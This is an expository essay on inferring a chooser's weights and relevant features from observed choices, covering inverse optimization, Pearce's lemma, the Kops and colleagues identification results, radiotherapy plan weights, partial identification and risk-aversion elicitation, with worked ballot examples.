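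Such a gap can remain even when the features vary. Suppose the parties disagree about how to divide a fixed increase of 8 between defence and aid. Adding 1 to both weights raises every platform's score by 8, so it can't change the vote. If the voter chooses (8,0) over (4,4) and (0,8), the weights may be (3,1), (1,−1) or (−1,−3). The vote reveals that the voter would rather spend money on defence than on aid, but not whether they want the money spent at all.

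In both cases, the weights can move in some direction v without changing any comparison, because v·(x* − x) = 0 for every rejected option x. If w explains the choice, so does w plus any multiple of v, which gives a line of weight vectors. Such a direction exists whenever the differences between the chosen option and the rejected ones do not *span* the feature space, meaning that some change in features is not a sum of multiples of those differences.

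With N features, the differences can span the space only if there are at least N rejected options. Limiting the weights on twenty features in every direction therefore requires a menu of at least 21 options. Even then, a cone of possible weights would usually remain. In the vote for B, for example, two differences span two dimensions, but the scaled w₁ can still be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Seeing more choices doesn't help if all the menus leave the same direction unconstrained.

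### Choices that no weighted sum explains

Suppose a fourth party offers (3,3) and the voter chooses it over A, B and C. This platform is the average of the other three, so its score is the average of their scores. An average can equal the highest of three numbers only if all three are the same, which here requires both weights to be zero. So no weighted sum with a nonzero weight can explain this choice, whatever the signs of the weights. But someone who thinks 3 is the right increase for each budget, and that anything above or below it is worse, would choose (3,3).

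The choice of (3,3) also refutes "more is better", since B offers more of both. A more interesting case is a voter who chooses (2,2) from the menu {(5,0), (0,5), (2,2)}. This choice is admissible when both budgets are goods, because each rival offers less of something. But for (2,2) to have the highest score, the weights must satisfy

2w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 5w₁ and 2w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 5w₂.

Adding these gives 4(w₁ + w₂) ≥ 5(w₁ + w₂), so w₁ + w₂ can't be positive. The choice therefore rules out all non-negative weights except (0,0). A linear chooser could still pick (2,2), but only by disliking both kinds of spending. For example, weights of (−1,−1) give (2,2) a score of −4 and each rival −5.

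An option is *supported* if it is best for at least one allowed weight vector, but papers differ on which weights they allow. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) requires only that the weights be non-negative and not all zero, while *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2019) requires every weight to be positive. Suppose we add to the original ballot a party that matches A on defence but cuts aid by 1, so that its platform is (5,−1). It ties for first among voters who care only about raising defence spending, so it is supported under the first definition. It is unsupported under the second, because A beats it whenever aid has a positive weight.

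Designers face the same problem when they start with weights and look for options. An engineer who wants to see the possible compromises between cost and safety might try many weights and record the best design for each. As *ParetoChat* (2026) explains, this method can miss designs that no other design beats on all counts, because they are unsupported. Some descriptions, including *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023), add that unsupported options lie inside the convex hull, the figure formed by all mixtures of the options. This is right for (3,3), but (2,2) is a corner of the triangle it forms with (5,0) and (0,5). It is in the interior only if we enlarge the triangle to include every platform that offers less than some mixture does.

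The party at (2,2) scores lower than at least one of (5,0) and (0,5) under all non-negative weights except (0,0). Half of (5,0) plus half of (0,5) is (2.5,2.5), which has more of both features than (2,2) and so scores higher under those weights. No party offers that mixture, but its score is the average of the scores of (5,0) and (0,5), so at least one of those two parties must score higher too.

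*Pearce's lemma*, a result from game theory (David Pearce, 1984), shows that this is the only way an option can fail. A player's belief assigns a probability to each thing that could happen, and an action's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs weighted by those probabilities. An action is a *best response* to a belief if no other action has a higher expected payoff. A *mixed strategy* picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities, and it *strictly dominates* an action if its expected payoff is higher whatever happens. The lemma states that an action is not a best response to any belief if and only if some mixed strategy strictly dominates it. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) applies this to an observer who sees one action and doesn't know the person's belief. The observer can rationalize the action unless it is strictly dominated.

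If we replace the possibilities with features and the probabilities with weights, the lemma implies that an option on a finite menu is best for some non-negative weights, not all zero, unless a mixture of options on the menu has more of every feature. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives the game-theoretic counterpart of (2,2), an action that is never a best response even though no single other action dominates it.

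One half of the proof is the argument about averages, and the other uses an imaginary contest. A critic tries to beat the chosen option with some mixture, while a defender picks non-negative weights, adding up to 1, to make the chosen option look as good as possible. If the chosen option is unsupported, the critic can answer any weights the defender announces with an option that scores higher. By the minimax theorem, the critic could do just as well by going first, so a single mixture beats the chosen option under all the weights the defender could pick. Those include weights that put everything on one feature, so the mixture must have more of every feature.

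Pearce was not the first to find this equivalence. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, traces a related result to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) proves the companion result that an action is the only best response to some belief unless a mixture of the other actions does at least as well in every case. The minister's choice of (4.5,2), for example, is halfway between A and B, so it can tie for best but can never be the only best option.

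### Picking one set of weights

To pick a single weight vector, Ahuja and Orlin start from *reference weights*, the analyst's best guess before seeing the choice, and change them as little as possible until they explain the choice. Suppose a pollster guessed (0.9, 0.1) and then learned that the voter chose B. This guess violates w₁ ≤ 4w₂. If we measure the change by the sum of the changes in the individual weights, the smallest fix is to raise w₂ to 0.225. If we measure it by the largest single change, the smallest fix is to move both weights by 0.1, to (0.8, 0.2). Scaled to add up to 1, both answers are (0.8, 0.2), which is at the edge of the range consistent with the vote.

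A pollster who had guessed (0.6, 0.4) would keep that guess unchanged. The method always returns one answer, but the vote determines only the range, and the reference weights determine where in that range the answer lies. Relying on the guess is reasonable when it comes from real knowledge. Geologists, for example, have rough estimates of how long a seismic wave takes to cross each part of a region. If they assume waves take the fastest route, they can use observed arrival times to correct those estimates.

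Another of Ahuja and Orlin's examples uses the same calculation to change actual costs rather than to infer them. A transport planner knows drivers' current travel costs and which traffic pattern would be most efficient, and wants the smallest tolls that would make drivers produce that pattern.

Ahuja and Orlin proved that if the original problem is a linear program, so is the inverse problem, for both ways of measuring the change. Large problems of this kind are therefore quite manageable. The inverse problem is harder when the options come in whole units, because the chosen option then usually lies in the interior of the region that the constraints describe, where no constraints are active. The analyst has to go back to one inequality per rejected option, and there may be an enormous number of them.

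A method published by Wang in 2009 adds these inequalities only as needed. It picks weights, searches for an option that scores higher than the chosen one under those weights, adds the corresponding inequality and repeats. Each search can be a hard problem. Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, look instead for weights that make the chosen option nearly the best. Their two models together found weights that put the chosen option within about 1% of the best possible score in 95% of 177 test problems, and within 0.001% in 68% of them.

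### When the choice is not quite optimal

A small error in the data can turn an informative edge point into an interior point that no weights explain. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, deal with this by finding the smallest shift that would make the observed point optimal for some non-zero weights. They prove that the solution is to move the point to the nearest side of the feasible set and take the weights that point straight at that side.

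Suppose the minister chooses (3.5,3). The nearest side is the one from A to B, about 0.73 away, so the fitted weights are (0.8, 0.2). If the minister had chosen (3,3.5), the nearest side would have been the one from B to C, giving fitted weights of (0.2, 0.8). A difference of half a unit in each budget reverses the apparent priorities. Shahmoradi and Lee (2019), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, show the same problem with four observed points inside a square. When they moved two of the points slightly, the fitted weights shifted from entirely on the vertical coordinate to entirely on the horizontal one.

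The fitted weights also look more exact than they should. Gupta and Zhang point out that even if the true choice was a corner, noise can cause the method to shift the observed point onto a side, where only one direction of weights fits. They suggest assuming the true choice was a corner. B is the nearest corner to both (3.5,3) and (3,3.5), so both observations then give a scaled w₁ between 0.2 and 0.8. This range seems to me to reflect the uncertainty in the example better, though it would be wrong for a minister who really was indifferent between the points on a side.

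To measure how well the fitted weights explain a choice, Chan, Lee and Terekhov propose a number ρ, modelled on the R² of statistical regression:

ρ = 1 − (distance to the nearest side) / (average distance to all the sides).

ρ equals 1 when some weights explain the choice exactly, and 0 when all the sides are equally far away, as at the centre of a cube. For the choice of (3.5,3), the distances to the four sides are about 0.73, 1.09, 3 and 3.5, so ρ is 0.65. There is no threshold for a good fit, and ρ depends partly on sides that have little to do with the choice. If the minister could also have cut either budget by up to 10, two of the sides would be much further away and ρ would rise to 0.90, although (3.5,3) would be no closer to optimal.

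ρ can also be high when the weights are badly wrong. Chan, Lee and Terekhov generated a factory's production plan from known hourly costs, altered it slightly and tried to recover the costs from the result. In one attempt they limited some costs relative to others, as a manager with partial knowledge might, and in another they required only that costs be positive. The estimates are scaled so that overtime costs 21.

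| | Regular time | Overtime | Idle time | Inventory | Backorders | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 14 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 17 | |
| Estimate with restrictions | 12 | 21 | 1.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 0.906 |
| Estimate without them | 42 | 21 | 21 | 209,895 | 21 | 0.999 |

The almost perfect fit comes from an absurdly high cost for inventory. The observed plan held no inventory in any quarter, so the method could put nearly all the weight on inventory without raising the plan's cost. Because the weights had to add up to 1, the other costs became tiny, which made the plan's measured error tiny too.

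### Weights from one radiotherapy plan

In radiotherapy for prostate cancer, a planner sets the intensities of many small beams to give the tumour enough radiation and the neighbouring organs as little as possible. Software can find the best plan for a given weighted sum of penalties, such as the average dose to the bladder, but planners usually find the weights by trial and error. *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy* (Chan, Craig and colleagues, 2014) used inverse optimization to recover the weights from plans that clinicians had approved.

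Chan, Lee and Terekhov applied this approach to one patient's plan from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. They didn't have the beam intensities, but they could calculate every penalty from the dose that each part of the body received. They tried four sets of penalties, and measured the error as the proportion by which the plan's weighted total of penalties exceeded the lowest achievable total. Doses are in gray (Gy), the standard unit of absorbed radiation. The femoral heads are the tops of the thigh bones.

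| Penalties included | Fitted weights | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| dose above 70 Gy to bladder and rectum | bladder 0.667, rectum 0.333 | 0.724 |
| the same, plus maximum dose to each femoral head | bladder 0.604, rectum 0.394, femoral heads 0.001 each | 0.737 |
| the same, plus average dose to bladder and rectum | average dose: bladder 0.591, rectum 0.063; above 70 Gy: bladder 0.326, rectum 0.001; femoral heads 0.010 and 0.009 | 0.947 |
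| all 18 penalties | seven weights above zero | 0.948 |

Adding the average doses improved the fit far more than anything else. In the six-penalty version, one gray of average dose to the bladder counts about nine times as much as one gray to the rectum, and Chan, Lee and Terekhov conclude that the bladder seems to have been the most important organ to spare for this patient. They checked the fitted weights by computing new plans from them. The six-penalty plan matched the clinical doses to the bladder and rectum more closely than the two-penalty plan. This is some evidence that the weights describe the clinical plan well, but they were fitted to that same plan.

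The individual weights are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. When Chan, Lee and Terekhov added a term that favours small weights to the 18-penalty version, only four penalties kept a weight above zero: the average doses to the bladder and rectum, and the maximum doses to the femoral heads. The fit was still 0.947. The weight on bladder doses above 70 Gy can therefore be 0.326 or zero with almost no difference in fit, so this one plan can't show whether the clinicians gave such doses any separate importance. *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*, by Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer, later used inverse optimization to look for a small set of penalties that reproduces what clinicians do.

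## Which features matter to the chooser: possible and excluded types

The weights fitted to the radiotherapy plan could not show which penalties the clinicians cared about. Kops and colleagues study which features matter to a chooser without assuming a weighted sum or any other formula for combining them. Often an observer needs only the list of relevant features. The paper's examples include whether jurors take race into account and whether investors consider a company's working conditions.

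### Admissibility without known directions

Kops and colleagues assume that each feature is good, bad or irrelevant in the chooser's eyes, and that the choice is admissible. The observer knows neither which features are relevant nor whether the chooser wants more or less of them. An *evaluation function* e keeps track of these unknowns. It assigns +1 to every feature the chooser likes, −1 to every feature the chooser dislikes and 0 to the rest, and at least one feature must not be at 0. The choice of x is admissible if there is no feasible y with

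e(i)yᵢ ≥ e(i)xᵢ for every feature i, and e(i)yᵢ > e(i)xᵢ for at least one.

The chooser's type is the set of features for which e is not zero.

This assumption is weaker than assuming the chooser has a ranking. Under it, someone who likes both kinds of spending can choose A when only A and B stand, and B when C joins them, although no ranking without ties fits both choices. Kops and colleagues compare their approach to the economist Pierre-André Chiappori's 1988 model of households. An outsider can't see how a couple reaches its decisions, so Chiappori assumes only that the couple never settles for one option when another would suit one partner better and the other at least as well. For the voter, the features take the place of the partners. Kops and colleagues also leave open why someone ignores a feature. A single-issue voter may lack the time to study every pledge, or may be taking a political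 stand.

A type is *possible* if the choice is admissible under at least one assignment of likes and dislikes to its features. Otherwise the choice *excludes* it. The observer can end up in one of these situations:

- The type is *not identified* if every type is possible.
- It is *partially identified* if some types are possible and others are not.
- It is *fully identified* if exactly one type is possible.

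### The test on the ballot

To apply the test, subtract each rejected party's platform from the platform of the party the voter chose.

| Vote | Rejected party | Difference in defence | Difference in aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | −1 | +4 |
| B | C | +4 | −1 |
| A | B | +1 | −4 |
| A | C | +5 | −5 |
| C | A | −5 | +5 |
| C | B | −4 | +1 |

If the differences in one feature include both a plus and a minus, the choice excludes the type that cares about that feature alone. For a vote for B, the defence column contains −1 and +4. A voter who cared only about defence would have done better with A if they wanted more of it and with C if they wanted less. The aid column also has both signs, so the vote excludes the aid-only voter too. A voter who likes both kinds of spending could admissibly choose B, since each rival offers less of one kind. This is the only possible type left, so the vote for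 B fully identifies the voter's type.

A vote for A excludes none of the types. A offers more defence spending and less aid than either rival, so the voter may like defence spending, dislike aid, or both. Similarly, C offers more aid and less defence spending than either rival, so someone who votes for C may like aid, dislike defence spending, or both.

If we don't assume that the voter uses a weighted sum, the vote for B still shows that both budgets matter to the voter, but not whether the voter wants them to go up or down. A linear chooser who votes for B must like both kinds of spending, but an admissible chooser might dislike both. For example, someone who wants the larger of the two increases to be as small as possible would pick B, where the larger increase is 4, over A and C, where it is 5.

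A choice between two options excludes no type of chooser, because the chosen option can't have both more and less of a feature than the single alternative. If A and B are the only candidates, a vote for B could come from a voter who dislikes defence spending, a voter who likes aid, or a voter who cares about both. A choice can exclude a single-feature type only if the menu contains one option with more of that feature than the chosen option and another with less.

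The test uses only the order of the options on each feature, so unlike the weights, it does not depend on the units. An observer who also knows whether the chooser wants more or less of a feature can exclude more types. For example, if the observer knows that the voter regards neither kind of spending as bad, a vote for A excludes a voter who cares only about aid, because that voter would have chosen an option with 4 or 5 in aid over A, which has 0.

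The assumption that a feature is either good or bad throughout its range is much harder to justify than admissibility. A voter who cares only about defence, and thinks an increase of 4 is exactly right, also votes for B. For this voter, more defence spending is good up to 4 and bad after that, which no evaluation function can express. So the vote for B doesn't show that both budgets matter unless we can rule out voters with an ideal level in mind. Ruling them out is usually easy for the price of a product but not for a defence budget.

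### Which sets of types can remain

If two types are possible, so is the type that combines their features. Let I and J be possible types, each with its own likes and dislikes. No alternative beats the chosen option for either type. Suppose one does for a chooser who cares about every feature in either set and shares I's attitude to the features in I and J's attitude to the rest. This alternative must be at least as good as the chosen option on every feature in I. It can't be better on any of them, or it would beat the chosen option for type I, so it must match the chosen option on all of I and be better on a feature that belongs only to J. But then it matches the chosen option on the shared features and is no worse on the rest of J, so it would beat the chosen option for type J, which contradicts the assumption that J is possible.

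If a choice could have been made by a voter who cares only about defence, and also by one who cares only about aid, it could have been made by a voter who cares about both. One choice can therefore never show that a voter cares about exactly one of the two.

The same reasoning shows when an observer can conclude that somebody ignores a feature. If a feature is added to a possible type, the choice can exclude the larger type only if some rejected option exactly matches the chosen one on every feature of the smaller type. Otherwise, every rejected option is worse on at least one of those features, and the added feature can't make up for that. No two of the parties A, B and C offer the same increase in either budget, so no vote on this ballot could show that a voter ignores defence or ignores aid.

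A different ballot could identify the voter's type. If the platforms are (5,1), (5,2), (5,3) and (0,5), and the voter chooses (5,2), then a defence-only voter is possible, because three platforms tie for the most defence spending. A voter who also cared about aid would have chosen (5,3) or (5,1), so the choice identifies the type as defence only. This inference is delicate because it relies on exact ties.

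Kops and colleagues also prove the converse: any collection of types that contains all its own unions is the set of possible types for some menu and some choice. To see how this works, consider a finance minister who decides on increases in defence, aid and health, subject to

x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3,

and to some looser limits that keep the menu bounded. The minister chooses (1,1,1). For a feasible set bounded by finitely many linear constraints, every possible type is also the type of some linear chooser, so we can work with weights. As in the earlier example of the minister, the weights that explain the choice are sums of non-negative multiples of the active constraints' coefficients, here (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). Every such sum except zero has either one nonzero weight, on defence, or three. So the only possible types are defence alone and all three features together.

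The general construction uses one constraint for each type in the collection, limiting the sum of the features in that type. Adding the coefficients of several constraints gives nonzero weights to exactly the union of their features. The collection already contains that union, so the construction allows no unwanted types.

With two features, there are seven conceivable answers to which types are possible, not counting "none". A choice can produce six of them. No choice can leave defence only and aid only both possible while excluding the combination.

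A small type and a larger one that contains it can also both be possible while a type between them is excluded. Kops and colleagues illustrate this with a pyramid whose corners are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Its points represent the budgets open to a minister who has 1 to spend on defence, aid and health, and who may leave some unspent but may not cut anything. The minister chooses (½,½,0). Someone who cares only about health, and wants it as low as possible, could have made this choice, and so could someone who likes defence and aid and dislikes health spending. But a minister who cared only about defence and health would have preferred (1,0,0) if they liked defence, or (0,0,0) if they disliked it, because health spending is the same at all three points.

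So {3} and {1,2,3} are possible, but {1,3} is not, even though it contains the first and is contained in the second. Working through the active constraints shows that {1,2} is also possible and that the remaining types are not. The observer can therefore conclude that defence and aid either both matter to this minister or both don't. Health may or may not matter if they do, and must matter if they don't.

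### When a choice excludes anything at all

Twenty features give far too many types to check by hand. But checking the twenty types that consist of a single feature is enough to find out whether a choice excludes any type, because if all of those are possible, so is every other type.

The moves from the chosen option to each of the others show why. An *orthant* is a region of space in which each coordinate keeps one sign, where zero counts as either. With N features there are 2^N orthants, so with two features there are four, the quadrants of the plane. Moving from A to B changes the budgets by (−1,+4), and moving from A to C changes them by (−5,+5). Both moves lie in the quadrant where defence falls and aid rises. From B, the move to A is (+1,−4) and the move to C is (−4,+1), which lie in different quadrants.

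When all the moves fit into one orthant, each feature either never rises or never falls. We can then suppose that the chooser likes the features that never rise and dislikes the others. No move improves any feature for this chooser, so the choice is admissible whichever features are relevant, and every type is possible. When the moves don't fit into one orthant, some feature rises in one move and falls in another. Someone who cared only about that feature could have done better whether they wanted more or less of it, so the choice excludes that type. A choice therefore excludes some type exactly when the moves don't fit into one orthant, and it then always excludes a single-feature type.

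This holds for linear choosers as well as for merely admissible ones. However, it tests only whether the choice excludes anything. In the pyramid example, the three single-feature checks exclude defence alone and aid alone, but showing that the combination of defence and health is also excluded takes a separate argument.

A choice from a narrow range of options can still be revealing, because the direction of the differences can matter more than their size. Add to the original ballot a party that is almost a copy of A, with the platform (5.1,−0.1). Before this addition, a vote for A excluded no type of voter. Now it excludes the defence-only voter, because the copy offers slightly more defence spending than A and B offers less. It also excludes the aid-only voter, because the copy offers slightly less aid than A and B offers more. The voter must therefore care about both, and might, for example,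 refuse any cut in aid and otherwise want as much defence spending as possible. Kops and colleagues use a similar example, in which the extra option can be as close to A as one likes. Their theory leaves no room for error, however, and a real voter may not notice a difference of 0.1.

### When only one type remains

A single choice can fully identify the chooser's type only if the menu's options differ in enough ways. The *dimension* of a menu is the number of independent directions in which its options differ, so a menu whose options all lie on a line has dimension 1. Kops and colleagues prove that with N possible features, full identification requires a menu of dimension at least N − 1. With 100 possible features, a menu of dimension 99 may be enough, but one of lower dimension never is.

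The proof uses weight vectors that leave every option tied. If the menu's dimension is N − 2 or less, there are at least two such vectors that are not multiples of each other. Every option ties for best under both, so both explain the choice. If they give nonzero weights to different sets of features, at least two types are possible. If they give nonzero weights to the same set, subtracting a suitable multiple of one from the other cancels one feature's weight. The resulting vector is nonzero and still leaves every option tied, but it involves fewer features, so again at least two types are possible. A finite menu's dimension is always smaller than its number of options, so full identification among twenty features requires at least twenty options.

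A menu of dimension N − 1 is enough only if the chosen option lies strictly inside it, meaning that the chooser could have moved both ways along every direction in which the options vary. For example, a minister might have to divide an increase of 8 between defence and aid, in any proportion. There are two features and the menu is a line, so its dimension is N − 1. If the minister chooses (4,4), either budget could have been larger or smaller, so only the combined type remains possible. If the minister chooses (8,0), every alternative offers less defence and more aid, so all three types remain possible.

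The condition is stricter for menus of dimension N. The available moves must include a whole orthant of the relevant features, with some room on every side, and each irrelevant feature must be free to move both ways while the relevant ones stay fixed. The four-sided menu from the previous section, with corners at (0,0), A, B and C, satisfies this at B. From there the minister could have cut both budgets, or raised either one by 1 while cutting the other by 4. Choosing B fully identifies the type, as the choice on the ballot did, but unlike that choice it also shows that the minister likes both kinds of spending. Someone who disliked both would have chosen (0,0), which no party on the ballot offered.

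### Admissible choices that no weights explain

On menus bounded by finitely many linear constraints, a type is possible for an admissible chooser exactly when it is possible for a linear chooser. Kops and colleagues derive this from a 1953 theorem by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell. On other menus, the two assumptions can lead to different conclusions about which types are possible.

No nonzero weights make the fourth party, at (3,3), the best on the ballot, but some voters could still choose it. Subtracting A, B and C in turn from (3,3) gives (−2,+3), (−1,−1) and (+3,−2). Each feature has both positive and negative differences, so choosing (3,3) excludes the single-feature types. A voter who likes both kinds of spending would have done better with B. But the choice is admissible for someone who dislikes both, since A has more defence spending, C has more aid and B has more of each. The voter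 who wants the larger increase to be as small as possible, and who chose B from the original ballot, now chooses (3,3).

So an observer who assumes a weighted sum must conclude that the assumption is wrong. An observer who assumes only admissibility concludes that both budgets matter to the voter and that the voter dislikes both. Neither observer would allow for a voter who thinks 3 is the right increase for each budget.

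The choice of (3,3) is admissible only because the ballot leaves out mixtures of the platforms. Kops and colleagues suggest that a questionnaire could offer every mixture. The voter could then move from (3,3) in any direction, and no type could admissibly choose it.

The 2023 draft blurs this distinction at one point. It gives a test for larger types on finite menus, which holds that a type is possible exactly when some weights on just those features make the chosen option best. The draft restricts the test to options that do not lie inside the figure formed by all mixtures of the menu, but the restriction is not sufficient when there are three or more features. Let the fourth party also promise to raise health spending by 1, so that the voter chooses (3,3,1) over (5,0,0), (4,4,0) and (0,5,0). This option is a corner of the figure. Someone who dislikes defence and aid spending and ignores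 health could still admissibly choose it, yet no weights on defence and aid alone explain the choice. The test is correct for linear choosers, and the simpler test based on signs is correct for both. (In 2026, Kops and colleagues cite a later version of the work, *Revealing Features from Pareto Optimal Choice*, from 2025.)

Curved menus create a gap even though they contain every mixture of their options. Suppose the minister can choose any changes in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 25 and chooses (5,0). A minister who cares only about defence would do this. One who also likes aid could do so too, because no other point on the disc offers as much defence spending. But no linear chooser with a nonzero weight on aid would choose (5,0). Moving to about (4.9, 1) gives up 0.1 in defence for almost 1 in aid, and smaller moves give up even less defence per unit of aid. So some move is worthwhile however small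 the weight on aid. A footnote in the draft states that every choice from the edge of such a disc fully identifies the type, but (5,0) and the three other points where the edge meets an axis are exceptions.

Someone who likes aid might still choose (5,0) because they maximize defence spending first and consider aid only to break ties. Yeon-Koo Che, Jinwoo Kim, Fuhito Kojima and Christopher Thomas Ryan studied rules of this kind in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (2020). A *Pareto optimum* is an outcome that nobody can improve for one person without making it worse for another, which is admissibility with people in place of features. They showed that maximizing a single weighted sum does not describe all the Pareto optima of a convex set, but that maximizing one weighted sum, then another among the options that tied, and so on, does.

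Kops and colleagues interpret these sequences as decision rules that one person might use. They suggest that future work could classify types by the number of steps needed, so a minister who needs one weighted sum would count as simpler than one who needs two. In their problem, unlike that of Che and colleagues, the directions of improvement are unknown. This is why the orientation of the menu matters so much to them, and that orientation depends on which features the observer uses to describe the options.

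### Describing the parties differently

A newspaper might report each party's total new spending and how much more it would spend on defence than on aid, instead of the two pledges. Each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so the newspaper's readers have the same information as people who saw the pledges.

| Party | Defence | Aid | Total | Defence minus aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
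| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The test can also be applied to the vote for B using the newspaper's features, total and difference. B's total is higher than both rivals' by 3, so a voter who cares only about total spending is possible. B's difference of 0 lies between its rivals' differences of 5 and −5, so the vote excludes a voter who cares only about the difference. A voter who cares about both is also possible. A single feature is therefore enough to explain the vote, whereas with the original features the vote showed that two matter.

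Nothing about the voter has changed. For a linear chooser, the two descriptions are related by

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂) × total + ½(w₁ − w₂) × difference.

The voter with weights (1,1) therefore has a weight of 1 on the total and 0 on the difference, so the same person cares about two features in the first description and one in the second. The defence-only voter, with weights (1,0), cares about one feature in the first description and two in the second, with a weight of ½ on each. Redescribing the features rotates the normal cone. In the original terms, the weights that explain the vote for B lie between (4,1) and (1,4), where neither weight is zero. In the new terms, they lie between (2.5,1.5) and (2.5,−1.5), a range that includes vectors with no weight on the difference. Kops and colleagues show the same effect with a picture of a menu that excludes no type until they rotate it.

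They address this problem by fixing the list of features in advance. The list is supposed to contain everything that could reasonably describe an option, and they assume the chooser uses nothing else. But the total and the difference are both reasonable descriptions of a budget. Adding them to defence and aid gives fifteen types, and the vote for B leaves twelve possible, excluding only defence alone, aid alone and the difference alone. With this list, no ballot could fully identify the type, because four features require platforms that vary in three dimensions, and platforms made of two budgets vary in at most two. A longer list may better reflect what voters might have in mind, but the observer can learn less from the vote.

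For linear choosers, the redescription doesn't change which rankings of platforms fit the vote. The vote still excludes the voter who ranks platforms by defence spending, although that voter's type, for whom both the total and the difference matter, is now possible because other voters of that type choose B. In one sense, both budgets also matter to every linear chooser who votes for B. Even the voter who cares only about the total likes a platform better when either budget rises and the other stays fixed. But under the newspaper's features, the question is whether the voter cares about moving money from aid to defence while the total stays fixed, and the vote doesn't settle that.

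We can't infer from "both budgets matter" that this voter has two separate concerns. The number of nonzero weights depends on the description, so it doesn't measure how many things a person has in mind. This also weakens at least the simplest form of the appeal to psychological realism that motivates Kops and colleagues. People may well attend to only a few features, but to use that fact, an observer has to know which features people think in.

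For choosers who are merely admissible, redescription also changes which people the observer considers. The voter who wants to keep the larger increase small always treats both defence and aid as bad, but has no fixed attitude to the difference between them. At a given total, they want the difference to be as close to zero as possible, so they welcome a rise in it when it is negative and dislike one when it is positive. The evaluation function cannot describe this changing attitude. In the newspaper's terms, the vote for B is therefore admissible only for someone who likes total spending, so the observer, without any new evidence, rules out the possibility that the voter dislikes both increases.

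Less tidy features make the problem worse. The size of the gap between the two budgets, ignoring its sign, is 0 for B and 5 for each rival. A voter who wants the budgets to rise in step cares only about this feature. The distance of a party's defence pledge from 4 is also a feature, and listing it allows for a voter who thinks 4 is the right increase. If any feature may go on the list, then so may "distance from the platform the voter chose", and a dislike of that distance explains every possible vote. The theorems exclude types only relative to a list someone drew up before seeing the choice. A treasury might justify listing defence and aid by pointing out that it can change each budget separately. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict how voters would respond to such changes, but it isn't evidence that voters think about spending in those terms.

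## Partial identification: what can be concluded from a set of possible values

Several values would usually explain a single choice, whether the observer wants to know a weight, a type or a whole ranking. Economists use the term *identified set* for all the values that fit both the data and the assumptions. If a linear chooser votes for B and we scale the weights to add up to 1, the identified set for the weight on defence runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

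Weights and rankings, like types, can be fully identified, partially identified or not identified at all. Economists usually call an unknown with only one remaining value *point-identified*. If the identified set is empty, at least one of the assumptions is false. How much a choice identifies depends on what the observer wants to know. The vote for B only partially identifies the weight on defence, which could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, but it point-identifies the weight's sign, because all of those values are positive.

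A bound is *sharp* if the same data and assumptions imply no tighter one. An observer who considered only the rejection of A would correctly conclude that the weight on defence is at most 0.8, but would miss the lower limit of 0.2 implied by the rejection of C. The two limits together are sharp because a linear chooser with any weight from 0.2 to 0.8 inclusive could vote for B. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that finding the sharp set can take great care even in simple problems. Looser bounds give less useful predictions and are worse at exposing a false assumption.

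### What more data would not cure

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision from identification problems. Imprecision comes from seeing only a sample and shrinks as the sample grows, whereas an identification problem remains however large the sample is. If the voter faced the same ballot a thousand times and always chose B, their weight on defence could still be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

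Opinion polls have both problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that recent American election polls commonly get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they approach. Suppose exactly 2% answer, and 60% of those favour B. The other 98% might all favour B or all oppose it, so B's support among everyone approached is between 1.2% and 99.2%. A poll ten times as large with the same response rate would leave the same range.

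To narrow the range, the pollster needs either a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't answer. If the pollster assumes that they resemble those who did, the estimate is exactly 60%. If the pollster assumes only that support among them is within ten percentage points of 60%, the estimate ranges from 50.2% to 69.8%. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger, so a pollster who reports 60% gives a more definite answer than one who reports the range, but has to defend a stronger assumption.

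### One pick from six gambles

Economists routinely use a single choice to measure how much a person dislikes risk. In a task that Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman developed from work by Hans Binswanger, the person picks one gamble from a short list. Each gamble pays a low or high prize with equal probability. Dawson (2026), in *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences*, analysed answers from an English study that gave people aged 50 to 75 the list below, with prizes in pounds.

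| Gamble | Low prize | High prize | Average | Risk aversion r of someone who picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 28 | 28 | above 3.46 |
| B | 24 | 36 | 30 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| C | 20 | 44 | 32 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
| D | 16 | 52 | 34 | 0.499 to 0.71 |
| E | 12 | 60 | 36 | 0 to 0.499 |
| F | 2 | 70 | 36 | below 0 |

The last column assumes that people maximize expected utility and that their utility from an amount x is x^(1−r)/(1−r), or the logarithm of x when r is 1. Economists call this form *constant relative risk aversion*. Someone with an r of 0 cares only about the average prize, while someone with a positive r would accept a lower average for less risk.

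To find where people switch from D to E, we look for the r that makes the two gambles equally good:

16^(1−r) + 52^(1−r) = 12^(1−r) + 60^(1−r).

When r is 0.5, each term is a square root. The left side is then 4 + 7.211 = 11.211 and the right side is 3.464 + 7.746 = 11.210. D's total is slightly larger, so the switch comes at a slightly lower r, 0.499. Comparing the other neighbouring pairs in the same way gives the remaining thresholds, though E and F need no calculation. Both gambles pay 36 on average and F is riskier, so only someone with an r of 0 is indifferent between them.

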